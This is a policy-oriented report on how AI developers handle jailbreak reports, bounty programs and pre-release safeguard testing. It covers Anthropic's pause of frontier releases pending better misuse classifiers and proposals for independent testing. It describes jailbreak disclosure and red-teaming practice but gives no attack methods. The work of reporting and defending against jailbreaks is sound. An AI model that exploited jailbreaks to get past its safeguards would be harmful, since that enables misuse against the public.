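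Reporting jailbreaks was still difficult a year later. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to do it. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies required researchers to be accepted into a bounty program and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks the company had already fixed.

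Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks pays nothing, but its rules are more open. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and warn other developers whose models have the same weakness. Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so permission to warn other developers may matter as much as permission to publish.

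Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their reporting programs. Google's reason was that fixing them takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Making new jailbreaks rarer does take much longer, but that doesn't justify refusing reports, since a developer can often block a reported attack and its variants within days.

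Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organization to receive reports, grade them and publish how often each model breaks, how badly, and how long repairs take. Outsiders could then estimate exposure, which they mostly can't do today. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities took a first step by releasing FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports to a center that has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. The tool still depends on developers choosing to respond.

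### What developers and governments require before release

OpenAI's safety framework lists suitable evidence for robustness, including how much effort red-teamers needed, how often jailbreaks turned up in earlier releases, and the results of public bounties. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes the company for not committing to these checks. An internal advisory group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and the review gave OpenAI 25% for proof that they are.

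Much of the US government's involvement works through requests and voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that the company first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, on June 26, 2026, at the government's request. OpenAI opened it to everyone two weeks later. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised the government, among other things, to share the new safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks so that the government can test them independently. This would provide the independent re-test that many repairs lack. But Anthropic promised pre-release access only to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and it specified no number of testing hours or passing score.

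Anthropic, a developer, has taken the strictest step so far. In an essay on November 30, 2026, its chief executive disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The pause delayed some launches and has no stated end date. It is separate from the six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model, which he announced in the same essay.

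The pause implies that defenses must get stronger as models become more capable, so a classifier that was good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next. The pause is also costly for a company that had just sold shares to the public, which makes it more credible than a promise. But the statement doesn't specify attacker hours, block rates or severity limits, so outsiders can't check whether the improved classifiers meet the standard.

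Legislation could let someone other than the developer decide when a fix is validated. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that misuse risk depends on both the safeguards and how developers test them. Amodei proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license, as reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). He would also block deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would still need to specify how long a defense has to last, against which attackers, and what counts as a break.
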